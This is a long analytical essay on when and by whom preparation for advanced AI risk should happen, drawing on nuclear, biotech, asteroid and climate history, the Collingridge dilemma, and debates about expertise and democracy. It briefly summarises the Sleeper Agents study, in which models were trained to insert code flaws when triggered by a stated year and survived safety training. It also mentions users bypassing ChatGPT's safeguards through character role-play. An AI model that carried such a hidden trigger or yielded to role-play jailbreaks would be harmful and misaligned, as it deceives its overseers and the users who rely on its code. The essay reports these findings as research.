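Alexander is right that uncertainty is not evidence of safety, but he is unfair to Cowen, who expected great upheaval and argued for going ahead partly because of the downsides of stopping. A better objection is that Cowen's agnosticism is selective. Just after saying that nobody can forecast the medium-term social effects of a radical technology, he predicted that the good would considerably outweigh the bad, that AI might prolong American dominance, and that waiting would produce a "more Chinese" version of the same problem.

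Alexander's own rule for ignorance fails too. He says that people who are totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent probability. But if they know nothing about the starship, they would have to give 50 per cent each to its being friendly, hostile and empty, which adds up to 150 per cent. The answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities, which is his objection to counting scenarios. He reached his figure of 33 per cent for human extinction from AI by thinking about AI, not by applying the rule.

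Cowen's suspicion of long arguments has some mathematical support. If an argument has nine independent parts and each is 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, which is much lower than most people would guess. But a 39 per cent chance of disaster is still far too high to ignore, and the same disaster might also come about in another way.

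Cowen's historical examples also concern the wrong kind of prediction. Nobody in Gutenberg's time could have foreseen the wars of religion, but engineers can say that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation, as *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* observed. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* added that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable, although some people had predicted it, and that those same people were now worried about controlling AI. Their record deserves some weight on what AI will be able to do, but less on whether governments and companies will react in time, because Kokotajlo's political forecasts did so badly.

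Uncertainty does rule out plans that depend on a date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of that November's revised forecasts, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no real chance, but worries that others now treat 2027 as the baseline. He writes that a plan is not good if it presumes more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

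## When a technology is concrete enough to prepare for

People who can't predict when a technology will arrive can still watch for signs that it is getting closer, and start preparing when they see one. Critics of abstract preparation mostly accept this. Hardly anyone thinks physicists should have kept quiet about nuclear weapons until one exploded, so much of the dispute is about how much of a technology has to exist before preparation makes sense.

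### The question of 2007

Utilitarian, a graduate student interested in effective charity, pressed Carrico's side for an answer in the comments on *Still More on Superlativity*. In which year would it first have been useful to discuss nuclear weapons in public, and which developments in physics and politics made that the right year? Utilitarian asked the same about biological weapons, and also whether private donors should have paid for better climate measurements before scientists agreed about global warming, so that they would agree sooner. Then came AI. Utilitarian suggested six achievements that might justify a serious effort on timelines and safety:

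1. Machine translation that beats a translator at the 90th percentile of the profession.
2. Computer vision that recognises objects better than people do.
3. Mathematical AI that proves major open problems in a form people can understand.
4. Medical AI that plans and initiates all of a patient's treatment, including surgery.
5. A simulated mouse brain that controls a real mouse's body through implants, so that nobody can tell it from an ordinary mouse.
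6. A robust theory of intelligence, built into a learning system that most computer scientists expect to match people in every field within five years.

James Fehlinger, a commenter who shared Carrico's view, thought nuclear weapons became concrete enough to prepare for in about 1939, when Einstein signed the letter to Roosevelt. He said a fission weapon was by then "a well-established technical possibility", whereas the kind of AI the preparers feared was not one at the time he was writing.

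The date is reasonable, but physicists knew less in 1939 than Fehlinger's explanation suggests. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium only in December 1938. In his letter, Einstein called a bomb conceivable but far from certain, and warned that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. It was 1940 before Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235, and their figure was much too low. Utilitarian similarly argued that the Manhattan Project began with huge engineering problems and no guarantee of solving them, but granted that far fewer steps lay between fission and the bomb than between the human brain and AI.

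Fehlinger agreed that the achievements in translation, vision, mathematics and medicine would be "pretty interesting developments". He did not comment on the mouse, and could hardly believe that Utilitarian was serious about the theory of intelligence. Utilitarian explained that the theory was there to show how absurd it would be to wait too long. Anyone who waited until most computer scientists expected human-level AI within five years would no longer have time for some of the preparation.

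### How much of the list AI has reached

Computer vision came first, roughly meeting the condition in 2015. That year, researchers at Microsoft brought a program's error rate below 5 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. A researcher who had trained himself on the same pictures got about 5.1 per cent wrong. One man's score is weak evidence of human ability in general, and the programs of that time still failed in poor light and at odd angles that people handle easily.

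Machine translation passed many professionals about nine years later. Each year a research conference has annotators mark the errors in human and machine translations of the same texts. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed the results and found that a human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. From English into Spanish it came eighth out of fifteen. The organisers then looked for harder texts, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) subtitled their report on the next contest "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

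People can still find sentences that machines translate wrongly. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, collected 3,456 examples, accepting one only if nearly all of about ten leading systems got it wrong. In one, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, so they must be men, but the systems used the Czech word for a female nurse. On a hard subset of the examples, the best of 29 models passed about 42 per cent. Yet fluent speakers who didn't know where the trap was rated the human translations 81 out of 100 and that model's 77, a remarkably small gap for sentences chosen to make machines fail. Neither study tested the best tenth of translators, so nobody has quite shown that machines meet Utilitarian's condition, but on ordinary texts in several major languages they are at least near it.

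In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond what most people would have asked for in 2007. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof, which he found with the company's Claude model, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

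Utilitarian had asked for proofs that people can understand, and so far nobody can follow this one. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean checks proofs at least as well as a human reader, so this proof serves the purpose of Utilitarian's condition if that purpose was to ensure correctness, but not if it was to let people learn from the machine.

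The Riemann hypothesis also had a special place in arguments about superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware because it was asked to prove the hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the proof the canary in the coal mine that people had named in advance. Williams adds that the ability might not carry over to much outside mathematics and programming, so the same systems could still struggle to plan a wedding. This possibility matters a good deal for how dangerous the systems are, but it is a weaker reason for not studying the question, since somebody has to find out how far the ability carries over.

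In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out a central stage of gallbladder removal on eight organs taken from pigs, without a surgeon guiding its movements. That is far from taking charge of a living patient from diagnosis to recovery. The use of AI in medicine is also a poor warning sign, because hospitals, regulators and insurers would delay it for years after the technology was good enough.

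A software copy of a mouse's brain is further off. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed in March 2026 that a software copy of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, could make a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the simulated fly can't form memories, because its connections don't change with experience. A mouse's brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

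Exin, another San Francisco company, instead used Claude to model a live mouse's responses, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026). For three nights, Claude chose pictures and sounds to present to the mouse, predicted its responses, compared the predictions with the recordings and updated the model. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night alone. The predictions improved, but Exin's chief executive said that single responses and new kinds of stimulus were still very hard to predict. A model that predicts some of one mouse's reactions still could not control the mouse's body. Researchers disagree about whether an emulated brain needs its original body or only an adequate one, as the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) explains. Utilitarian's test avoided that problem by giving the simulation a real mouse to control.

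Nobody has a robust theory of intelligence, and most experts still don't expect AI to match people in every field within five years. But engineers didn't need such a theory to build systems that prove famous theorems.

AI has clearly reached some of the achievements that Fehlinger found interesting and is close to another. A critic who says it is still too early to prepare now has to say what else must happen first. A critic who, like Carrico, never names such a development can keep saying "not yet" whatever happens.

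This supports the early preparers less than it may seem to. People who work on AI safety now can examine and test real systems, so much of their work is no longer preparation in the abstract. The achievements justify that work, but they don't show that anything written in 2007 was useful.

Fehlinger had a good reason to doubt that AI was concrete enough to prepare for. He thought the people preparing for it imagined a machine that reasons by applying explicit rules to explicit facts. He quoted at length the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that this approach would fail because people's understanding of everyday life is largely know-how that nobody can write down as facts. Fehlinger concluded that such a machine would never exist. He was too sure of that, but engineers did make most of their progress with networks that learn from examples. Any safety work that depended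 on the older design would have lost most of its value, even if the people who did it were right that AI was coming.

### Four earlier dangers

Utilitarian's historical questions have better answers than the ones Fehlinger gave. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when nobody knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He tried beryllium and indium without success, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to give up the patent. Within weeks he learned that uranium splits, and he asked the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

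Szilard's secret had protected little, since he did not know how to start the reaction either. But he had spent five years thinking about what would follow if somebody did, and he acted on the news faster than almost anyone. Early in 1939 he asked physicists in New York and Paris to stop publishing their measurements of the neutrons released by fission. The Paris group refused and published. That summer he helped draft Einstein's letter. By 1940 American physicists were holding back their papers, and Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a result showing pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water, which may have slowed them down.

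In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Secrecy therefore had almost no effect while the danger was abstract, but it had large effects, both helpful and harmful, once physicists had something definite to hide.

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 were much closer to the technology they were preparing for. In 1971 Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974, after other laboratories had shown how easy it was to join DNA from different species, Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to suspend the riskiest work. About 140 people, most of them biologists, then met at Asilomar and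 agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for those that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into official guidelines in 1976.

Nobody had fallen ill, so the danger was still a guess, but biologists could test it. They put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria and found that the combination was less infectious than the virus alone. The authorities then relaxed the rules. The biologists also bred a weakened bacterium that depended on nutrients it would not find in the gut. The Foresight Institute later proposed the same safeguard for replicators, but unlike the institute, the biologists could check whether it worked.

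Asilomar succeeded on its own terms. Having a concrete technology to assess improved the group's technical judgments, but it didn't make the group more representative. Most of the participants wanted to do the research, and they left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. Carrico could reasonably object to that.

Astronomers had a still firmer starting point. Craters and fossils showed that large asteroids had struck the Earth, and in July 1994 people watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and it finished only slightly late. None of the asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Utilitarian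 thought that governments had waited for too much certainty before they paid for the search. That seems right, since searching the sky costs little and harms nobody.

Early climate research was good but had much less effect than it deserved. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Charles David Keeling began continuous measurements in Hawaii in 1958 and within a few years showed that the concentration was rising. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a doubling would cause 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius of warming, a range that later assessments kept for decades. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but yearly emissions from fossil fuels have since grown by more than half.

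Better measurements in the 1940s, which Utilitarian's imagined donors could have paid for, would have produced an earlier warning but probably not earlier cuts, because governments and companies made little use of the warning they had. This supports Carrico's claim that struggles over money and power decide what happens, but it isn't a reason to wait, since negotiators in 1992 could hardly have started without the science.

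In these cases, early work helped most when people had something to measure, even if the disaster itself was hypothetical. But asteroids and the atmosphere are easy cases, because studying them doesn't hasten the danger the way the warning about the bomb did.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem of timing, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know which changes it needs. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

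American companies, for example, began selling leaded petrol in 1923, when dropping it would have meant little more than choosing another additive. By the 1970s researchers had strong evidence that small amounts of lead harmed children, but refineries had built their business around the additive and millions of engines relied on it. The United States did not finish removing it from road fuel until 1996. Ignorance was only part of the problem, because some doctors had objected in the 1920s and the industry had paid for much of the research that reassured people.

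Collingridge wanted people to favour technologies and policies that they could easily reverse, and to keep looking for mistakes, rather than try to predict better. This is close to Popper's advice to tackle problems one at a time. It also fits Carrico's position, because it doesn't require a picture of the final outcome. It helps least when the first serious mistake can't be reversed, as people who worry about superintelligence fear. In that case, some decisions may have to come early.

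### How long preparation takes

Suppose that preparing for a technology takes one team ten years, and that the clearest warning comes four years before the technology does. If the team waits for the warning, it will have done only four years of the work when the technology arrives. To be ready in time, it must start six years before the warning, when the evidence is weaker. Waiting for strong evidence of danger therefore works only if that evidence arrives early enough for the team to finish preparing.

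The example assumes that a year of early work is worth as much as a year of late work. It may be worth less, because the early team doesn't know what the technology will look like. The money for those six years could instead hire more people once the warning comes. The later hires would know what the technology looked like, but they would get in one another's way, and some tasks can't be hurried.

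Let *f* be the fraction of the early work that turns out to be useful. Extra people could do the same amount of work after the warning, and *p* is the fraction of its full value that the work would then have. Starting early gives 4 + 6*f* years of useful work, while saving the money gives 4 + 6*p*. The figures below are invented.

| Useful fraction of early work (*f*) | Useful fraction of extra late work (*p*) | Start early | Save the money for later |
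|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 years | 4 years |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.8 years | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 years | 7 years |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.6 years | 7 years |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.6 years | 4 years |

Starting early is better when *f* is larger than *p*. If nine-tenths of the early work is wasted and half of the extra late work is useful, the team that starts early ends up with about a third less useful work. Neither side can settle the question of when to start by arguing about how dangerous the technology is.

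The answer also depends on the task. Training researchers, negotiating treaties and building trust between governments take years however much anyone spends, so *p* is low. This work can also be useful for many technologies, so *f* is high. For detailed safety rules for a machine that nobody has designed, *f* is low because most of the rules will probably be wrong, and *p* is high because engineers could write better ones fairly quickly once the machine exists. Philosophical work on what an AI should value is harder to classify, because both fractions may be low.

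Utilitarian didn't think an earlier start was always better. If governments were going to become much wiser, five years of preparation starting in ten years might be worth more than twelve years starting immediately. But AI developed later would have far more computing power available as soon as it worked, so a delay might make its arrival more abrupt.

Utilitarian also argued that people could have worked out some Cold War precautions before anyone had a nuclear bomb, including rules for securing weapons and the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. It needed only ordinary teleprinters, so the delay was not technical. But in 1935 nobody knew which two countries would need it, and a planner might easily have chosen London and Berlin. People could have recognized early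 that nuclear rivals would need a fast way to talk, but the agreement could not be made until there were nuclear rivals to make it.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, where people had not even landed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI research was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat when they arrived.

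The two comparisons differ mainly in how much warning they allow. A colony's population grows slowly and is easy to count, so the colonists would see overpopulation coming for decades, and they would understand Martian life far better than planners on Earth could. But they would need air from the first day. Ng was right if AI becomes dangerous gradually and visibly, but Russell was right if a very capable system could do irreparable harm soon after it is switched on.

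Russell's version also assumes that people are already building the ship. This was partly true in 2015, when a few laboratories were openly trying to create general AI, but nobody knew what design they would end up with. Google researchers did not introduce the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, until 2017. An engineer planning the ship's air supply needs to know the number of passengers and the size of the cabin. Ng's remark was therefore more reasonable as a comment on what an AI researcher could usefully do that year than as a judgment about the danger. The remark is a poor guide in 2026, when the systems exist and researchers can test them.

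Even a clear sign can appear with little warning and leave the date of the technology's arrival uncertain. Before the Riemann proof came out, Williams reports, superforecasters had put the chance of AI solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent. Suppose a group had decided to begin ten years of preparation only when AI solved such a problem. If the *AI 2027* forecast is right that AI will be able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027, the group would finish about nine years too late. If human-level AI arrives in 2050, the experts' median date, the group would finish about fourteen years early.

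## Whether a small group can know and decide what a good outcome is

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release energy, so the physicists had to work out whether each reaction would set off another. They decided the margin of safety was satisfactory, and they were right. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski told this story in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. Although a public vote would not have improved the calculation, everyone on Earth had a stake in the answer, and almost nobody knew the physicists were asking the question.

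The case against preparing in the abstract separates two objections to small groups that critics often conflate. The objection about knowledge is that a few people cannot make a technology go well because they lack much of what they would need to know. The objection about legitimacy is that people whose lives are at stake should have a say even if the few are right. More information could answer the first objection but not the second.

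### What one group cannot see

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument about knowledge against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that an economy runs largely on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One shipper knows of a steamer that is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will soon be free. No planner could collect such facts, because they change daily and the people who hold them often couldn't write them down. Prices let people use the facts anyway. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

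James C. Scott, a political scientist, extended the argument from economies to states in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and fell. The first generation of trees did well, but the second did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill people gain by doing something in a particular place, and thought planners tended to destroy it. The worst disasters, such as Soviet collectivisation, required a simplified plan combined with great confidence in science, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist.

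Only some of this applies to extreme technologies. Hayek's remedy was the market, but nobody can buy a slightly lower chance of human extinction, and a company that risks everyone's life does not pay for the risk. His argument is a reason to distrust a detailed central plan for AI, but not to expect competing companies to find a safe one. Scott's planners commanded police and armies, whereas the early preparers mostly wrote papers, so his warnings apply to what such a group might do if it gained power.

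Practical knowledge of a technology also doesn't exist until people use it. In 2000 nobody had lived with molecular assemblers, so the Foresight Institute would have learned little about what that would be like even by consulting a million people. Once a product exists, its users discover things its makers missed. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, for example, people found they could get round its safeguards by asking it to play a character who had none.

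Hayek granted that a well-chosen body of experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. Whether a given AI system will obey its operators is mostly a scientific question. Its effects on schools, wages or friendships depend much more on the kind of knowledge Hayek was concerned with, which is dispersed among many people.

A wider group can help even when nobody in it has special local knowledge. Scott Page, a social scientist, explains why in *The Difference* (2007). If people estimate a quantity and someone averages their estimates, then

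error of the average = average individual error − diversity

where all three terms are squared distances. The individual error is measured from the truth, and diversity is how far the estimates lie from their own average. Suppose the true figure is 50, and two groups of four make these invented guesses:

| Group | Guesses | Average guess | Average individual error | Diversity | Error of the average |
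|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded experts | 70, 72, 78, 80 | 75 | 642 | 17 | 625 |
| Mixed group | 20, 40, 70, 90 | 55 | 750 | 725 | 25 |

Members of the mixed group are individually less accurate, but their mistakes nearly cancel out. This is the best form of the argument from knowledge as applied to AI, because it doesn't depend on markets or on anyone having used the technology. It fails if outsiders all err in the same direction, as most forecasters did when they underestimated AI's progress.

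### How clever people go wrong

Cegłowski thought very clever people were unusually vulnerable to long abstract arguments and unusually good at passing them on. He said a listener can judge a strange claim by examining the argument itself, which is the inside view, or by looking at who is making it and in what circumstances, which is the outside view. He imagined visitors in funny robes who live in a remote compound and offer a proof that a UFO will arrive in two years. Even if the listener can't refute the proof, the robes and the compound are reasons to suspect a cult.

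He gave arguments of both kinds against fears of superintelligence, but the outside view is the most relevant to small groups. He saw a group of rich and talented people who believed the fate of the universe depended on them, and concluded that they were "the wrong people to be running a culture".

The outside view is useful when a listener can't check an argument, but the conclusion depends heavily on whom the speaker is compared with. In early 1939 a stranger might have taken Leo Szilard, a refugee with an alarming theory about uranium, for a crank. Cegłowski also compared AI risk to string theory because nobody could test it by experiment with the technology of 2016. That complaint was fair at the time, but researchers can now test many claims about how AI systems misbehave, so they have less need to judge one another by appearances.

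Another of his arguments is close to Hayek's. He said that intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation, and that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. He meant this as a reason to doubt that a lone machine could take over the world. That point is weaker against present systems because they learn from much of what civilisation has written down, though they still depend on chip factories. The argument is stronger against the idea that a few brilliant people could plan the transition for everybody.

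Cegłowski half-jokingly called for better science fiction, especially by Stanisław Lem, who had lived through war and totalitarian rule and had few illusions about utopias. More seriously, he told programmers to ignore the geniuses running their industry and think for themselves about the ethics of AI as it already existed, including surveillance and the ways people could use AI to exploit one another. Such programmers might well notice harms that their employers overlook, but they are still a small group, and his proposal gives nobody else a say.

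### The charge of elitism

Ben Goertzel knew the people he criticised and shared many of their expectations. He objected to what he called "Friendly AI vanguardism", the idea that making a superintelligence safe is so difficult that only a tiny, extraordinarily rational elite can be trusted with it. Goertzel had the impression that the Singularity Institute's early plan was to gather brilliant people who would build such a machine in secret. He found a politer version in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom wrote that an international project might have to isolate its scientists physically and limit their communication with the world to one vetted channel. Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer whom Goertzel consulted, called this "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few.

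In the same passage, Bostrom separated the people who do the work from the people who choose its aims. He wrote that all of humanity might sponsor the project through the United Nations and employ a single scientist. Goertzel found this alarming, but the principle is ordinary enough, since voters fund hospitals and leave the operations to surgeons. The scientists' isolation is more open to criticism, because sponsors who can hear from them only through one channel can't easily find out whether they are doing what the sponsors asked.

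Goertzel's best objection is to Bostrom's reason for wanting so few people. Bostrom thought trial and error would play little part in learning to control a superintelligence, so progress might depend on extreme intellectual ability. Goertzel replied that researchers could experiment on weaker systems, for example to find out when an AI that has been cooperating turns on its makers. Researchers have since begun such experiments. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Many competent engineers can do such work and check one another's results, although nobody knows how well the results will apply to a superintelligence.

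Goertzel wanted people to develop advanced AI in the open, as his own OpenCog project did, so that it would benefit from the technical and moral insight of the whole world. He admitted that a dictator or terrorist group could copy the code, but guessed that they would move more slowly than everyone else. Publishing the code exposes people to the risk that he is wrong without their agreement. They can contribute to the code, but they can't refuse the risk, and nobody can take the code back if he is wrong.

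He also proposed an "AI Nanny", a moderately advanced AI that would protect humanity from dangerous technologies while people worked out what to do next. He conceded that this would be a kind of police state, though a compassionate one. Somebody would have to decide what the AI forbade, so the proposal would bring back the elite he had rejected.

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, the economist Glen Weyl (2019) argues more broadly against technocracy, which he defines as the view that most government should be left to experts chosen for their merit. He counts the rationalist and effective altruist communities, from which many of the preparers came, as technocratic. His main premise is that every formal system of knowledge leaves out something important, and that the omissions tend to reflect the limited experience of whoever built it. Outsiders may notice what is missing, he says, but they can't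 put it in the experts' language soon enough to prevent a disaster. He therefore wants designers to assume that ordinary citizens know things the design needs, and to explain their work plainly enough for those citizens to criticise and change it.

Weyl's remedy is more practical than Cegłowski's and more democratic than Goertzel's, but Scott Alexander found its target hard to define. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, he observes that nobody defends technocracy, just as nobody defends elitism, and suggests that the word may just be an unfriendly name for evidence-based policy. He has a point, because citizens who reject a sound vaccine study aren't supplying information that the study missed. However, Weyl's premise is most plausible where evidence is thin, as it was for superintelligence in 2019, because experts working from projections have few facts that could show them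 what they left out.

Critics also called Weyl, who designs voting and market systems, a technocrat himself. *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat* contrasts a Covid plan he helped write at Harvard with the much better approach of Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. Even if this criticism is fair, it shows only that Weyl has trouble following his own advice.

### Whose good outcome

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, so their criticism came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021) they accept that studying global catastrophes is vital but object to the most influential way of doing it, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope of transcending human limits through technology, an ethics that gives enormous weight to future lives, and the belief that humanity should develop its technology as far as possible. Few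 people hold all these views, and Cremer and Kemp argue that a field dominated by those who do will make recommendations that other people have good reason to reject.

One of Bostrom's examples of existential risk is a society that survives but never reaches technological maturity. Suppose the people of the world voted, generation after generation, to live comfortably with roughly the technology they have. Many of them would call this a good outcome, but by Bostrom's definition it could be an existential catastrophe.

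Cremer and Kemp also worry that people who believe everything is at stake may accept dangerous remedies, such as emergency powers or mass surveillance. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, described a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone from building a weapon of mass destruction. He was examining what might be necessary if such weapons became easy to make, and did not recommend building the system now. But a government looking for an excuse could ignore that condition, much as the ethicists Nordmann criticizes leave out the "if" in their own arguments.

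They propose separating the study of how humanity might go extinct from the ethical question of what future people should want. They would also borrow methods from established risk assessment, bring in people with different backgrounds and values, and let the public deliberate about what to do. The separation is the most useful of these proposals because almost everyone wants humanity to survive, so researchers can study how to prevent extinction without first agreeing on an ideal society. People will still disagree about how much freedom or growth to give up for a small reduction in the risk.

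In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to keep his own values out of the decision. He suggested that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wished to be, wherever those improved wishes agreed. This is a serious answer to the complaint that a few programmers would impose their tastes on the world. But somebody would still have to specify how the machine works out those wishes and what it does when they conflict. Anyone who objected to the result could be told that a wiser version of themselves approved. The group would no longer choose the outcome directly, but it would choose the procedure that produces it, and outsiders will find that power harder to see.

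### Minorities that were right

Defenders of small groups can point out that most good causes began with one, and that a small group can see a real danger that an elected government neglects. In December 1998 Zackie Achmat and a few others founded the Treatment Action Campaign in Cape Town to demand medicine for South Africans with HIV. Thabo Mbeki, who became president after his party won about two-thirds of the vote in 1999, doubted that HIV caused AIDS. The campaign grew into a mass movement, and in 2002 it won a Constitutional Court case that obliged the government to provide a drug that protects babies from infection at birth. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that the government's delays in providing treatment led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives.

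Animals are a harder case, because they can never speak for themselves. In 1824 about two dozen reformers in London founded what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals. Future generations can't vote either, so their interests can count only if some living people speak for them without their permission.

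These precedents help the preparers less than they first appear to, because the patients and animals were already suffering and anyone who doubted it could check. The HIV campaigners' experience also supports the argument from knowledge. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how patients in early American drug trials spoiled the results by sharing their pills or secretly taking other medicines, because they did not want to die on a placebo. Activists understood this sooner than many statisticians and helped researchers design trials that patients would stick to. The activists were a small group with local knowledge that the experts lacked, an advantage that a group preparing for a machine nobody has built does not have.

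Even so, a small group doesn't need a majority's permission to give a warning. The campaigners were trying to persuade everyone else, and so are people who write papers about superintelligence.

Majorities neglect preparation even where AI is not involved. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward politicians for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about fifteen dollars of damage. So a government that closely follows its voters' wishes will tend to prepare too little.

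Weyl has promoted quadratic voting, a system that might help. *Glen Weyl on radical institutional reforms* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is a long interview with him about this and other ideas. Under quadratic voting, everyone gets the same number of credits to spend across many issues, and casting *n* votes on one issue costs *n*² credits. Suppose 100 people are very worried about a danger and spend 100 credits each, which buys 10 votes apiece, or 1,000 in all. If 900 people mildly oppose spending money on it and use one credit each, they have 900 votes and lose, though they would have won an ordinary ballot by nine to one. But the system measures only how much people care, so 100 people with a groundless fear would win too.

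### Democracy for its own sake

Whether these failures justify leaving the decision to a small group depends on why democracy matters. Some people value it for its results, because public argument exposes mistakes and voters can remove bad rulers. They should be willing to make exceptions where a small group reliably does better, as most countries do when they let central banks set interest rates. Others value democracy for itself, because nobody is entitled to rule adults without their consent. As the philosopher David Estlund put it in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Carrico's democratic commitments are largely of this second kind.

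People who value democracy only for its results have to show that public decisions about superintelligence would turn out better, and the evidence on disaster spending is discouraging. Those who value it for itself don't need such evidence, but they have to accept that the public may choose badly. Readers of Carrico or of Cremer and Kemp can easily confuse these two positions and conclude that a fairer process must also be safer.

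The need for consent also grows with how much a group's actions affect other people. Writing about a risk imposes almost nothing on them. A company that builds a machine it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone imposes 80 million expected deaths on a world of 8 billion people, very few of whom have been asked. Stopping development harms people too, since, as Goertzel points out, a benevolent superintelligence in 2030 might save his life, while one in 2300 would almost certainly come too late. People who would ban the technology therefore also need public consent, though later voters could lift a mistaken ban.

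### What insiders and the public expect

If a small group simply knew more than everyone else, the argument from knowledge would lose much of its force. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. A Korean summary of their report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), sets out the design:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
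|---|---|---|
| Dates in August 2026 | 11–23 | 9–12 |
| Respondents | 10,980 | 1,334 |
| Source | Online panel that people choose to join | Internal poll covering every department |
| Weighting | To match the adult population | None |
| Future year in the questions | 2027 for half, 2030 for half | 2030 for all |
| "Don't know" offered | Yes | No, but staff could skip questions |

The survey listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then,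 compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

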